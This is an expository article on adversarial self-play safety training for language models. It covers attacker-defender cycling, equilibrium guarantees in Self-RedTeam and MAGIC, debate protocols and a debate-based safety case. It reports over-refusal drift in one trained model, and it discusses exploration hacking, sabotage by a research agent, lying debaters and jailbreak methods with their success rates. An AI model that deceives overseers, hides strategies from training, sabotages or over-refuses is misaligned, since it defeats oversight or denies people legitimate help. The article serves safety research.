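# Non-transitive cycles in self-play: how to judge whether adversarial safety training has reached equilibrium

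## Self-play, equilibrium and cycles in a small example

Self-play trains an AI system by having it compete against current or past copies of itself, or against an opponent that learns at the same time. It comes from game-playing programs, and some AI safety methods now use it. In these methods, an attacker model looks for prompts that draw harmful answers from a defender model, the defender learns to resist them, and the two keep training against each other. Game theory motivates this approach because, at the game's equilibrium, the defender has a guarantee against every attack the game contains, including attacks that never came up in training. But learning in games often cycles instead of reaching the equilibrium. A defender in such a cycle can beat every attacker it met recently and still lose to a much earlier attacker or a new one.

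Self-play is attractive because nobody has to find opponents for the agent. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that an agent learns almost nothing from games against a much weaker player. In self-play, the opponent improves at the same pace as the agent, which keeps the games close enough to learn from. IBM researchers used self-play in 1992 to train the backgammon program TD-Gammon. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules, and reached superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

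More recent successes include games with hidden information, which are harder. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe a program for Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. It beat the most decorated human player, Pim Niemeijer, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Even plain self-play can work very well. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online strategy game only against its current self, with no store of past opponents, and it beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

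All of these results are against particular opponents, though. Sokota and colleagues spread Niemeijer's 20 games over three weeks and told him that the program would not adapt to him, so he had a fair chance to look for a weakness. That is a better test than most, but it involved only one player.

Self-play also has a reputation for instability. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, discusses early in its self-play chapter why stable self-play is hard to achieve. A very small game is enough to show the problem.

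### Three attacks and three defences

Suppose that an attacker has three families of attack on a chatbot, such as role-play stories or requests in a rare language, and that the defender has three defences, each of which works well against a different family. Assume, for illustration, that an attack succeeds 5% of the time against the matching defence and 65% of the time against either of the others.

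| Attack success rate | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Defence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 5% | 65% | 65% |
| Attack 2 | 65% | 5% | 65% |
| Attack 3 | 65% | 65% | 5% |

The attacker wants a high success rate and the defender wants a low one. Any change in the rate helps one player exactly as much as it hurts the other, so this is a zero-sum game. A policy, or strategy, is a player's full rule for choosing moves, such as "always use defence 2". A policy that chooses at random among several others, such as "toss a coin between defences 1 and 2", is a mixed strategy.

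A best response is a policy that does best against one fixed opponent. The best response to attack 1 is defence 1. Against defence 1, the attacker has two best responses, attack 2 and attack 3, which each succeed 65% of the time.

### Training by taking turns

The simplest training scheme keeps one player's strategy fixed while the other learns a best response, then swaps their roles. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) lists this scheme, called iterated best response, as one of several older algorithms that its method generalises.

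Suppose the attacker starts with attack 1. The defender learns defence 1, and the success rate drops to 5%. The attacker then finds attack 2, which succeeds 65% of the time. The defender responds with defence 2, and the rate drops to 5% again. The defender is now no longer protected against attack 1, which would succeed 65% of the time, but the attacker has moved on to attack 3 and doesn't try it.

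| Who has just updated | Attack in use | Defence in use | Success rate | Success rate of the best available attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 1 | 1 | 5% | 65% |
| Attacker | 2 | 1 | 65% | 65% |
| Defender | 2 | 2 | 5% | 65% |
| Attacker | 3 | 2 | 65% | 65% |
| Defender | 3 | 3 | 5% | 65% |
| Attacker | 1 | 3 | 65% | 65% |
| Defender | 1 | 1 | 5% | 65% |

The last row is the same as the first, so the cycle repeats. The attacker could have broken its ties differently and gone back from attack 2 to attack 1, which would give a shorter loop. But no way of breaking ties ends the loop, because in each of the nine combinations one player gains by switching. That player is the attacker when attack and defence match, and the defender when they don't.

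Suppose a team records the attack success rate after every defender update. The log shows 5% every time, for as long as training runs. Each entry is correct, but it covers only the attacker that the defender has just trained against. The defender's worst case, in the right-hand column, is 65% throughout. A defender that had learned to stop all three attacks at once would produce the same log, so the team can't tell from the log which kind of defender it has.

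The example builds in forgetting by making the defender choose one defence at a time. A large neural network might well keep an old defence while it learns a new one, and how much it keeps is an empirical question. But forgetting does happen in practice. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of its program for the video game StarCraft II, called forgetting the most salient drawback of self-play. An agent may keep improving against itself but forget how to beat an earlier version, and so end up "chasing its tail". A common remedy is to play against a mixture of all past versions. DeepMind found that this was not enough for StarCraft II, and added agents whose only job was to expose the main agent's flaws.

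A policy can also fit its training partner too closely without any visible cycle. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a laser tag game in several runs that differed only in the random seed, then paired players from different runs. The average reward fell by 34% on one small map and by 72% on another.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Whether this kind of turn-taking makes an agent stronger overall depends on the structure of the game. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so an agent that keeps beating its latest version keeps improving. In a non-transitive game, C may beat A. In rock-paper-scissors, the standard example, paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors. An agent that repeatedly learns to beat its latest version will go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its predecessor each time.

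Balduzzi and colleagues write that self-play "assumes transitivity". It treats a local improvement (the new agent beats the last one) as a global one (the new agent beats all the earlier ones). Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) likewise conclude in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that plain self-play is effective in transitive games but can fall into cyclic learning patterns in non-transitive games.

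Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, the two players in the attack-and-defence game have different roles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) handles such games by having each side play both roles once and comparing the results. A policy then consists of an attack and a defence. We can call attack 2 with defence 1 "rock", attack 3 with defence 2 "paper", and attack 1 with defence 3 "scissors". When paper meets rock, paper's attack succeeds 65% of the time and rock's attack 5%, so paper wins by 60 percentage points. Scissors beats paper by the same margin, and rock beats scissors. These three policies are also the combinations that appear in the training table after each attacker update, so the training run was cycling through rock, paper and scissors.

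### The equilibrium, and what it is worth

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. No pair of single moves qualifies here, because at least one player can always gain by switching, so the equilibrium must be in mixed strategies.

Let the defender pick each defence with probability one third, with a new draw for every attempt and no way for the attacker to see the draw in advance. Any attack then meets its matching defence a third of the time, and its success rate is

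(5% + 65% + 65%) / 3 = 45%.

The attacker's choice of attack, or mix of attacks, makes no difference. Likewise, if the attacker picks each attack with probability one third, every defence lets through 45%. So the defender can keep the rate from rising above 45%, the attacker can keep it from falling below 45%, and neither can improve on this alone. That payoff, which both players can secure, is the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value if the players can mix their strategies.

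Using each defence one third of the time is the defender's only optimal strategy. If the defender uses defence 1 with probability p, attack 1 succeeds at a rate of 65% − 60% × p, and the same formula holds for the other two pairs. A best-responding attacker chooses the attack whose matching defence is used least, so the worst case depends only on the smallest of the three probabilities, which is largest when all three are equal. A mix of 50%, 30% and 20% has a worst case of 53%. A coin toss between defences 1 and 2 has a worst case of 65%, no better than a single defence, because it never uses defence 3 against attack 3.

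Work on learning in games often distinguishes the last iterate, which is the policy at the end of training, from the average strategy, which is the mixture of all the policies produced during training. In the three-step loop of the table, the defender spends a third of its updates on each defence, so its average strategy over full loops is exactly the equilibrium mix, although its last iterate is always a single defence. If the attacker had alternated between attacks 1 and 2, the average would have been the coin toss, with a worst case of 65%. Averaging helps only if training produces the right policies in the right proportions. A less crude update rule might settle down, but theorists have proved that several common ones cycle too.

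Two measures express how far a policy or a pair of policies is from equilibrium. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines a policy's exploitability as how much worse it does against a best-responding opponent than the value of the game. The last defence in the training run has a worst case of 65% in a game with a value of 45%, so its exploitability is 20 percentage points.

The NashConv of a pair of strategies is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response, and it is zero exactly when the pair is an equilibrium. In this example, training ends with attack 1 against defence 1, where the attack succeeds 5% of the time. The attacker could raise this to 65% by switching, a gain of 60 percentage points. The defender is already playing its best response and could gain nothing, so the NashConv is 60 points.

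*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gets the same quantity by adding up how far each player's worst case falls short of the value. The defender's shortfall is 20 points, and the attacker's is 40 because a defender who knows that attack 1 is coming can hold it to 5% instead of 45%. The sum is again 60.

The literature uses the word "exploitability" inconsistently. Timbers and colleagues define it as the NashConv of a pair divided by the number of players, which would be 30 points here. Lanctot and colleagues note that in two-player games people use the word for the NashConv itself, which would be 60. So somebody could correctly report an exploitability of 20, 30 or 60 points for the same training run. Below, the word always means the shortfall of a single policy, which is 20 points in this case.

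An agent can look far worse on these measures than in its match results. Timbers and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning method to train an agent on Leduc poker, a toy version of the game with six cards. It lost 0.72 per game on average to a program built to approximate the equilibrium, as a weak but reasonable player might. But its NashConv was 4.78, so a best-responding opponent would have taken about 2.4 per game from it. A player that chose every move at random had a NashConv of 4.74, so the trained agent was slightly worse than random when judged by its worst case.

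The value of the example game is 45%, which means no defender can hold a competent attacker below that rate. A rate of 5% in the training log can therefore only mean that the attacker is playing badly. Nobody knows the value for a real chatbot, so a low rate in its log can be mistaken for a strong defense when the attacker is weak.

A 45% attack success rate is also not a good result. A defender at the exact equilibrium has an exploitability of zero, yet nearly half of all attacks on it succeed. Equilibrium means that the defender is making the best possible use of the defences it has, so the result will be poor if those defences are poor. More training on the same three defences will not bring the rate below 45%, and lowering it further requires changing the game.

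Suppose the developers add a fourth, general defence that lets through 20% of every family of attack. The defender's best policy is now to use it all the time, and the value of the game falls from 45% to 20%. Yet training by alternating best responses would never pick it. Against attack 1 alone, defence 1 lets through 5% and the general defence 20%, so the defender learns defence 1, the attacker switches to attack 2, and the cycle continues.

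## State what an equilibrium would guarantee

At the equilibrium of the three-attack game, 45% of attacks still succeed. Researchers who propose adversarial safety training, however, prove that no attack succeeds at the equilibrium of their games. The results differ because each of the three defences had a weakness, while the proofs treat refusing to answer, which a real chatbot can always do, as safe against every prompt.

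The best-known proof is in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Their method, Self-RedTeam, trains one language model to play both attacker and defender.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

In the game that Liu and colleagues analyse, the attacker writes a prompt and the defender replies to it. A separate model, called the reward model, gives the exchange a score between −1 and 1. The defender's objective is to maximise this score and the attacker's is to minimise it, so the game is zero-sum. An unsafe reply scores −1, and a safe reply scores 0 or more, depending on its quality. A refusal counts as safe but unhelpful and scores 0 on every prompt.

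Under Theorem 1, if the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to any prompt scores at least 0, which means it is safe. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose the policies form an equilibrium, but the defender gives an unsafe reply, scoring −1, to some prompt x.
2. The attacker could send x every time and hold the defender to −1. At an equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching, so its current policy must already hold the defender to −1.
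3. The defender could refuse every prompt, which scores 0 against any attacker.
4. The defender would therefore gain by switching, so the policies don't form an equilibrium after all.

The guarantee covers any prompt x that the attacker could send, even if x never came up in training.

Both switches in the proof are drastic, though, since the attacker starts sending only a single prompt and the defender starts refusing everything. Training changes a model in small steps, so it can stop at a pair of policies that no small step improves, even though a drastic change would still increase one player's reward. The theorem doesn't apply to such a pair. It also covers only prompts that some attacker policy in the game could send, and "safe" means that the reward model scores the response as safe.

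Step 2 assumes that the attacker gains whenever the defender loses. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that safety games are inherently not zero-sum, because the attacker's and defender's objectives are not perfectly opposed. If the attacker is also rewarded for variety, for example, it might do better by varying its attacks than by sending x every time, in which case the contradiction disappears.

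### How much harm remains near equilibrium

Real training will at best end near an equilibrium, so an evaluator needs an approximate version of the theorem. Suppose the best possible attacker can push the defender's expected score no lower than −ε, for some small ε. This condition depends only on the defender, so it can hold however weak the trained attacker is. Because the defender can always refuse, the value of the game is at least 0, and any defender with an exploitability of ε or less meets the condition.

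Take the simplest payoff first, where a harmful reply scores −1 and every other reply scores 0. If the defender gives a harmful reply to prompt x with probability h, its expected score on x is −h. The attacker could send x every time, so −h can't be lower than −ε, and therefore

h ≤ ε.

With an exploitability of 0.01, no prompt draws a harmful reply more than 1% of the time. This limit applies to each attempt, so someone who sends the same prompt 100 times, and gets an independent reply each time, has up to a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

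The bound gets much worse once safe replies can earn points for being useful. Let s be the highest score that a safe reply can get. The expected score on x is then at most −h + (1 − h) × s, and requiring this to be at least −ε gives

h ≤ (s + ε) / (1 + s).

| Highest score of a safe reply (s) | Harm allowed at ε = 0 | At ε = 0.01 | At ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 10% | 13.6% |
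| 0.5 | 33.3% | 34% | 36.7% |
| 1 | 50% | 50.5% | 52.5% |

Liu and colleagues use values of s up to 1. At s = 1, the bound is (1 + ε)/2, so even a defender with zero exploitability may do harm half the time on some prompts.

This can happen even in a game with only two prompts. One is a request for bomb instructions, where the best reply is a refusal, which scores 0. The other is a question about medicine doses, where a careful answer scores 1 and a dangerous one scores −1. The attacker always sends the bomb request, and the defender always refuses it. If the attacker sent the dose question instead, the defender would answer carefully half the time and dangerously the other half, for an average score of 0.

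This is an exact Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The attacker would still get 0 if it switched to the dose question. The defender can't do better than 0 on the bomb request, and improving its answer about doses wouldn't raise its payoff because the attacker never asks about them. Yet if asked about doses, the defender would give dangerous medical advice half the time.

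Theorem 1 doesn't rule out the example because its proof assumes that the defender has one reply, with one score, for each prompt. Language models usually sample their replies at random. For such a defender, the same proof shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0, so good replies can offset bad ones. The defender has to give its best reply to prompts that the attacker sends, so this problem arises only on prompts that the attacker doesn't send, which are the ones people wanted the guarantee to cover.

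A payoff that ignores usefulness would restore the tight bound, but refusing everything would then be an optimal policy. An evaluator can also count only harmful replies when testing the finished defender, whatever payoff the training used. But then an equilibrium of the training game no longer implies that the count will be low, so evidence of a low count has to come from the test.

### A best reply to every prompt

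*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) notes this weakness and proposes a stricter standard, subgame perfect equilibrium. It trains the attacker and the defender as separate models and treats the attacker as moving first, with the defender seeing the move. Each possible prompt then starts a subgame in which the only remaining move is the defender's reply. A subgame perfect equilibrium requires the defender to reply as well as possible in every subgame, including those the attacker never starts, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires good replies only to the prompts the attacker sends.

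In the two-prompt game, the coin toss over medicine doses fails this stricter test because it averages 0, while the careful answer would score 1. To pass, the defender must give the careful answer every time.

Wen and colleagues' theorem makes two assumptions. For every prompt, a refusal or other fallback reply must score at least 0, and some reply must achieve the highest possible score for that prompt. The second assumption always holds if the number of possible replies is finite. Under these assumptions, every reply that the defender gives with positive probability at any subgame perfect equilibrium scores at least 0. This follows because a random mix of replies can match the best reply's score only if every reply in the mix has that score, and the best reply scores at least as high as the fallback.

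The proof doesn't involve the attacker, so this theorem, unlike Theorem 1, holds whether or not the game is zero-sum. It also means the conclusion is rather close to the assumption. If safe replies always score higher than unsafe ones, then a defender that gives the highest-scoring reply to every prompt gives safe replies. The theorem doesn't address how to get such a defender, which is the hard part.

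The stricter condition does fix the bound. Suppose the defender's expected score on every prompt is within δ of the best score available there, which we can call M. The same algebra as before gives

h ≤ δ / (1 + M),

which is never more than δ, since M is at least 0. Rewarding useful replies no longer loosens the limit.

Training scores can't confirm that the guarantee holds "on every prompt", because they show only the average shortfall over the prompts the attacker sends. An average shortfall of 0.01 is compatible with a defender that always fails on one harmful request, as long as that request makes up no more than 1% of the attacker's prompts. If the attacker never sends the request, the average contains no information about it. The defender may still handle it well because it has learned something general, but that depends on how neural networks generalise, and game theory doesn't guarantee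 it.

### What the proponents say about getting there

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that "achieving exact NE [Nash equilibrium] and zero empirical harmfulness is challenging in practice". An appendix adds that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training converges to one. The main text nevertheless calls "a fully secure LLM" the theoretical endpoint of their procedure. "Endpoint" suggests that training moves closer to the equilibrium, but Theorem 1 doesn't show that it does.

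Jaques (2025), one of the paper's senior authors, was a little more cautious in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a talk on the same work. She said that the game is "at least pointing us in the right direction to a provably safe model", and ended by repeating that the defender is fully safe if the game converges to the Nash equilibrium. The written summary published with the talk omits that condition and describes the defender as having theoretical guarantees against any adversarial prompt. Anyone who reads only the summary could easily take those guarantees to be a property of the trained model.

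In the MAGIC paper, Wen and colleagues call computing an exact subgame perfect equilibrium "generally intractable" for large language models, because there are so many possible texts. They approximate it with a gentler version of the turn-taking that cycled in the three-attack game, and the theorem gives no reason to expect this version to converge.

*DACE* (2026), a later method that keeps MAGIC's game, is more explicit that the guarantee is a property of an idealised equilibrium. It reports that deep reinforcement learning instead drifts into local optima, where the attacker keeps repeating a few successful attacks and the defender forgets earlier ones.

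### Debate

Debate, a second family of safety proposals, relies on equilibrium in much the same way, but its purpose is to let humans supervise AI systems on questions that are too hard for humans to judge directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) originally proposed a game in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. This game is also zero-sum.

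The proposal rests on an empirical claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim is true, Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. For a formal version of debate, they also prove that with optimal play, a judge who can do only quick computations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

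Counting primes is one example. Alice states how many primes there are below a very large number, and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and test whether that number is prime, but if Bob plays optimally, a false total will always be caught.

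Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with close to optimal play. Two programs argued about which digit a picture showed by revealing six pixels in total to a judge that couldn't see the rest. One program always argued for the true digit and the other always lied. A search algorithm picked the moves, so no debaters were trained. The honest program won 88.9% of the time, compared with the judge's 59.4% accuracy on six random pixels, but the liar still won about one game in nine.

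In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues said they knew of no theory that explains why self-play should converge stably to optimal play. They also described how debate might cycle. Both debaters learn to be honest, then they forget how to point out lies, and one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. They hoped that if debaters at the equilibrium were honest, debaters near it would be too, but they called this "far from a solid argument".

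Equilibrium doesn't guarantee honesty, either. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, analyses a very simplified debate with two possible answers. The debaters answer in turn, and each wants above all to be the one the human picks, but also slightly prefers the human to be wrong. When the true answer is slightly easier to argue for, the debaters all tell the truth at the subgame perfect equilibrium if there is an even number of them, and all lie if there is an odd number.

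### Debaters with limited computing power

The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Realistic debaters run into the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater hides a flaw where neither side can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob can run a quick test and learn that she is wrong, but to say which range holds a factor, he would have to factor the number, which may be infeasible.

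*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents a protocol with a strong guarantee for a narrower class of problems. A debater who defends a correct answer has a computationally feasible strategy that guarantees a set chance of winning, whatever the opponent does. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that humans could check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brings back the step-by-step splitting and changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each. Alice earns points by showing that one of his probabilities is too high or too low. If she has hidden a flaw that neither of them can locate, Bob can slightly lower his probability for every subclaim, and she has no good way to prove him wrong.

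Their result uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player (here Alice) commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. The result requires that, on nearly all questions, she can answer all the subquestions and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims rarely overturn the conclusion.

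The theorem's standard for an approximate equilibrium is strict. The permitted error in each player's payoff is ε/ρ^(d+1), where ρ measures how much an error can grow from one level of the argument to the next and d is the number of levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in which ρ = 4, where the claim is backed by two-thirds of the published studies on a drug. With three levels and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees 95% correct answers if both players are within about 0.00004 of their best payoffs, in a game where payoffs run from −1 to 1. Bob must also have a response this close to optimal for every strategy Alice could commit to, much as the defender in MAGIC needs a best reply to every prompt.

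The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The error came from a faulty definition of stability.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria are enough for training, and that Alice's average payoff will show whether it has worked. But that payoff can mislead if Bob is weak. Their theorem limits the payoff a dishonest Alice can get against a Bob who responds well to her, and against a weak Bob she might get as much as an honest Alice would. The 5% in the training log of the three-attack game likewise looked good because the opponent was poor.

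The newest protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), is meant to give a guarantee that depends less on the opponent. Bob can either contest a subclaim or object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose Alice claims that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her, when fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the papers she counts then don't support her, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, one miscounted paper could overturn her majority, and Bob wins by objecting.

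Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy in this game, meaning it is a best response to anything the opponent does. Their result holds for each question, while the older prover-estimator guarantee, which they call "technically much weaker", holds only on average over many questions. They add that dominant strategies are much easier to train for in practice.

That last point is plausible, since the three-attack game cycled because no defence was the best response to every attack. A player who has found a dominant strategy never gains by leaving it, but may not lose anything either. As long as Alice makes only true claims, Bob loses whether or not he can still spot a false one, so nothing in training maintains that skill. The cycle that Irving and colleagues described in 2018 is therefore still possible.

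### A safety case built on equilibrium

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how much work the word "equilibrium" would have to do in practice. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They need four claims:

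- training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game;
- at such an equilibrium the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases;
- continued training keeps the error rate low after deployment;
- the setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

The theorems about debate support only the claim about mistakes at equilibrium, not the claim that training reached it. For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues distinguish a local equilibrium from a global one, the same distinction between small and drastic changes that matters in the proof of Theorem 1. Their evidence for a local equilibrium is that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look roughly reasonable. This evidence is weak, because the log in the three-attack game was also perfectly flat.

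The step from local to global is harder still. The evidence Buhl and colleagues offer, which they call weak, is that efficient algorithms exist for games small enough to write out as a table, but debate between language models is too large for that. Buhl and colleagues say they have no good evidence that training won't get stuck in a local optimum. Their main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training won't reinforce them. Nobody yet knows how to rule this out robustly, and they call it "a major gap". They don't think a strong alignment argument based on their sketch is possible at present.

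One suggested check is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that she wasn't playing below her ability. This check can be applied to a real model, unlike the equilibrium theorems.

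## Check that training plays the game in the theorem

Theorem 1 applies to a game with two independent players, one payoff and a free choice of prompts. If a training run changes any of these, the game is different and the theorem doesn't apply to its equilibrium. An evaluator therefore has to write down the game that was actually trained and redo the argument for it. Self-RedTeam is a good example because Liu and colleagues describe their training in detail and two other teams have tested the resulting models.

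### What Self-RedTeam trains

Self-RedTeam uses a single model as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. The attacker rewrites a seed prompt into an attack, and the defender replies to it. Each role first writes reasoning that the other doesn't see. Liu and colleagues took 26,000 seeds, half harmful and half benign, from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreak prompts. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the defender receives the rest unchanged. The attacker should turn a benign seed into a prompt that looks dangerous but isn't, which the defender ought to answer.

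The judge, a classifier called WildGuard, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains *a* points for a harmless reply and loses *a* points for a harmful one. It also gains *b* points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses *b* points for doing the opposite. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's.

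| Defender's reply | Score on a harmful prompt | Score on a benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | a + b | a − b |
| Harmless answer | a − b | a + b |
| Harmful answer | −a − b | −a + b |

Training also includes several things not in this table. Both players get a bonus for using the required format, and the attacker gets another if WildGuard gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed. A penalty discourages both roles from drifting from the reference model (the model before training). The model can also train at the same time on 30,000 ordinary replies from the original model, to keep it good at conversation.

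### What the changes do to the guarantee

The proof of Theorem 1 requires refusal to score 0 on every prompt, and here it doesn't. If a = b, refusing a benign prompt and giving a harmful answer to it both score 0. The defender might then gain nothing by switching to blanket refusal, in which case the proof doesn't reach its contradiction.

A different argument works better. Suppose some defender could refuse every harmful prompt and answer every benign one harmlessly. It would score a + b, the maximum, against any attacker. The value of the game is then a + b, and an equilibrium defender has to reach that score on every prompt the attacker could send. A harmful answer scores at least 2a less than the maximum, so a defender with exploitability ε gives one with probability at most

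ε / (2a).

With a = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.5%, even for a defender that samples its replies at random. The payoff in Theorem 1 allowed 50.5% when useful replies could score up to 1, so the trained payoff is better in this respect. The bound is looser if ε is an average over all the training prompts. The attacker rewrites only half of them, and that half is split equally between harmful and benign seeds, so a single bad prompt can affect only a quarter of the exchanges. The same ε then allows four times as much harm on that prompt.

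The bonuses for format and matching labels are a separate problem, because one player can earn them without the other losing anything, so the full game is not zero-sum. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat the bonuses as a soft way of enforcing constraints on the players. They say that Theorem 1 applies "verbatim" to the game between players that obey those constraints.

One of these rules, however, forbids the defender from refusing benign prompts, so it excludes the defender that the proof of Theorem 1 relies on, which refuses everything. The argument from the maximum score fixes the proof, but only if a perfect defender is possible.

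The bonuses also have to be large enough to enforce the rules. Part of the appendix's evidence that they were is that the defender's rate of harmless replies in training settled near 100%. But the log in the three-attack game looked just as good. WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, which the training didn't use, still succeeded against the five trained models between 21% and 54% of the time.

The appendix doesn't deal with the drift penalty, which can make an attack not worth sending even if it always works. An attacker that always sends the same prompt incurs a penalty of 0.01 times the negative logarithm of that prompt's probability under the reference model. If the prompt has 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which the reference model would have written with a probability of 1%, the attacker loses 4.6 points. When a = b = 1, the best and worst scores are only 4 points apart,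 so the penalty is larger than anything the attack could gain. In the second step of the proof, the attacker gains by switching to the prompt that the defender handles badly, but it wouldn't gain by switching to a prompt like this one.

The appendix doesn't cover the added conversation data either, though this data affected the results. For Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, self-play without the data lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts to 27.2%. With the data, the rate was 37.2%. On a set of "do anything now" (DAN) jailbreaks, the rate was 4.0% without the data and 10.6% with it. But the data also raised the model's win rate against GPT-4o on a test of general helpfulness from 21.0% to 38.1%. The extra data was needed because the payoff table gives full marks to any harmless answer to a benign prompt, even a useless one.

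### How well the trained models resist attacks

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models and two versions of Llama 3.1, for up to 200 steps each. The table gives attack success rates for the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, with the conversation data included. The first three tests use fixed lists of prompts, while each of the last three uses an attack method that adapts to the target model.

| Test | Before | After |
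|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, adversarial prompts | 16.9% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial prompts | 74.2% | 37.2% |
| HarmBench, precomputed attacks | 13.1% | 6.4% |
| PAIR | 21.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 17.0% | 10.5% |
| X-Teaming, over several turns | 76% | 66% |

X-Teaming, in the last row, spreads a request over several turns of conversation, while the training game has one prompt and one reply, so an equilibrium of that game doesn't cover X-Teaming's attacks. The poor result can't be explained just by the attack being adaptive, since PAIR is adaptive too and its success fell by half, as it did for the fixed lists. The test used only 50 harmful requests, so the drop from 38 successes to 33 could easily be chance. For the 3B model, the success rate fell further, from 88% to 62%.

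Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on fixed prompts, with the same judge and conversation data, to find out how much the moving attacker contributed. At 14B, self-play did better on the adversarial prompts in WildGuardTest (8.0% against 12.2%) and WildJailbreak (37.2% against 50.5%), and about the same on the DAN jailbreaks. At 7B the advantage was smaller, and on HarmBench's precomputed attacks it disappeared (16.1% against 15.9%). So self-play helps somewhat, but much of the improvement comes from safety training that involves no game.

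### Blanket refusal as an equilibrium

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) makes two objections to Self-RedTeam. The first is that the game in Theorem 1 has very different equilibria. Suppose the attacker sends only malicious prompts, on which no reply scores better than a refusal. Refusing everything is then a best response for the defender. Refusing these prompts and answering all others as helpfully as possible, as an ideal defender would, is also a best response. Both strategies score 0 against this attacker, so training against it can't distinguish them.

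This is correct for the theorem's payoff but not for the one used in training. In Self-RedTeam, half the seeds are benign, and the defender scores 2b points lower for refusing a benign prompt than for answering it. Liu and colleagues included benign seeds for this reason. After training, Qwen2.5-14B still answered 96.9% of benign prompts written to look like jailbreaks, compared with 99.2% before.

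But the incentive doesn't always work in practice. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B without the private reasoning or the conversation data, it answered only 52.8% of those prompts, although the payoff penalised refusing them. Training can stop partway towards blanket refusal, even though blanket refusal isn't an equilibrium of that game.

### One set of weights for two opponents

The second objection concerns the shared weights. Write y_A for the attacker's prompt, y_D for the defender's reply, r for the defender's score and π_θ for the model with weights θ. According to La Malfa and colleagues, the combined update follows the average of

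r × [∇ log π_θ(y_D | y_A) − ∇ log π_θ(y_A)].

Each ∇ log π_θ term is the direction to change the weights to make a text more likely. The first term comes from the defender's objective and the second from the attacker's. The second has a minus sign because the attacker's score is −r.

If the defence holds, r is positive, and the update makes the safe reply more likely and the failed attack less likely. If the attack succeeds, r is negative, and the update makes the harmful reply less likely and the attack more likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the changes to the reply and the attack conflict because they act on the same weights, and that the model ends in a "stagnant middle ground" with both roles compromised.

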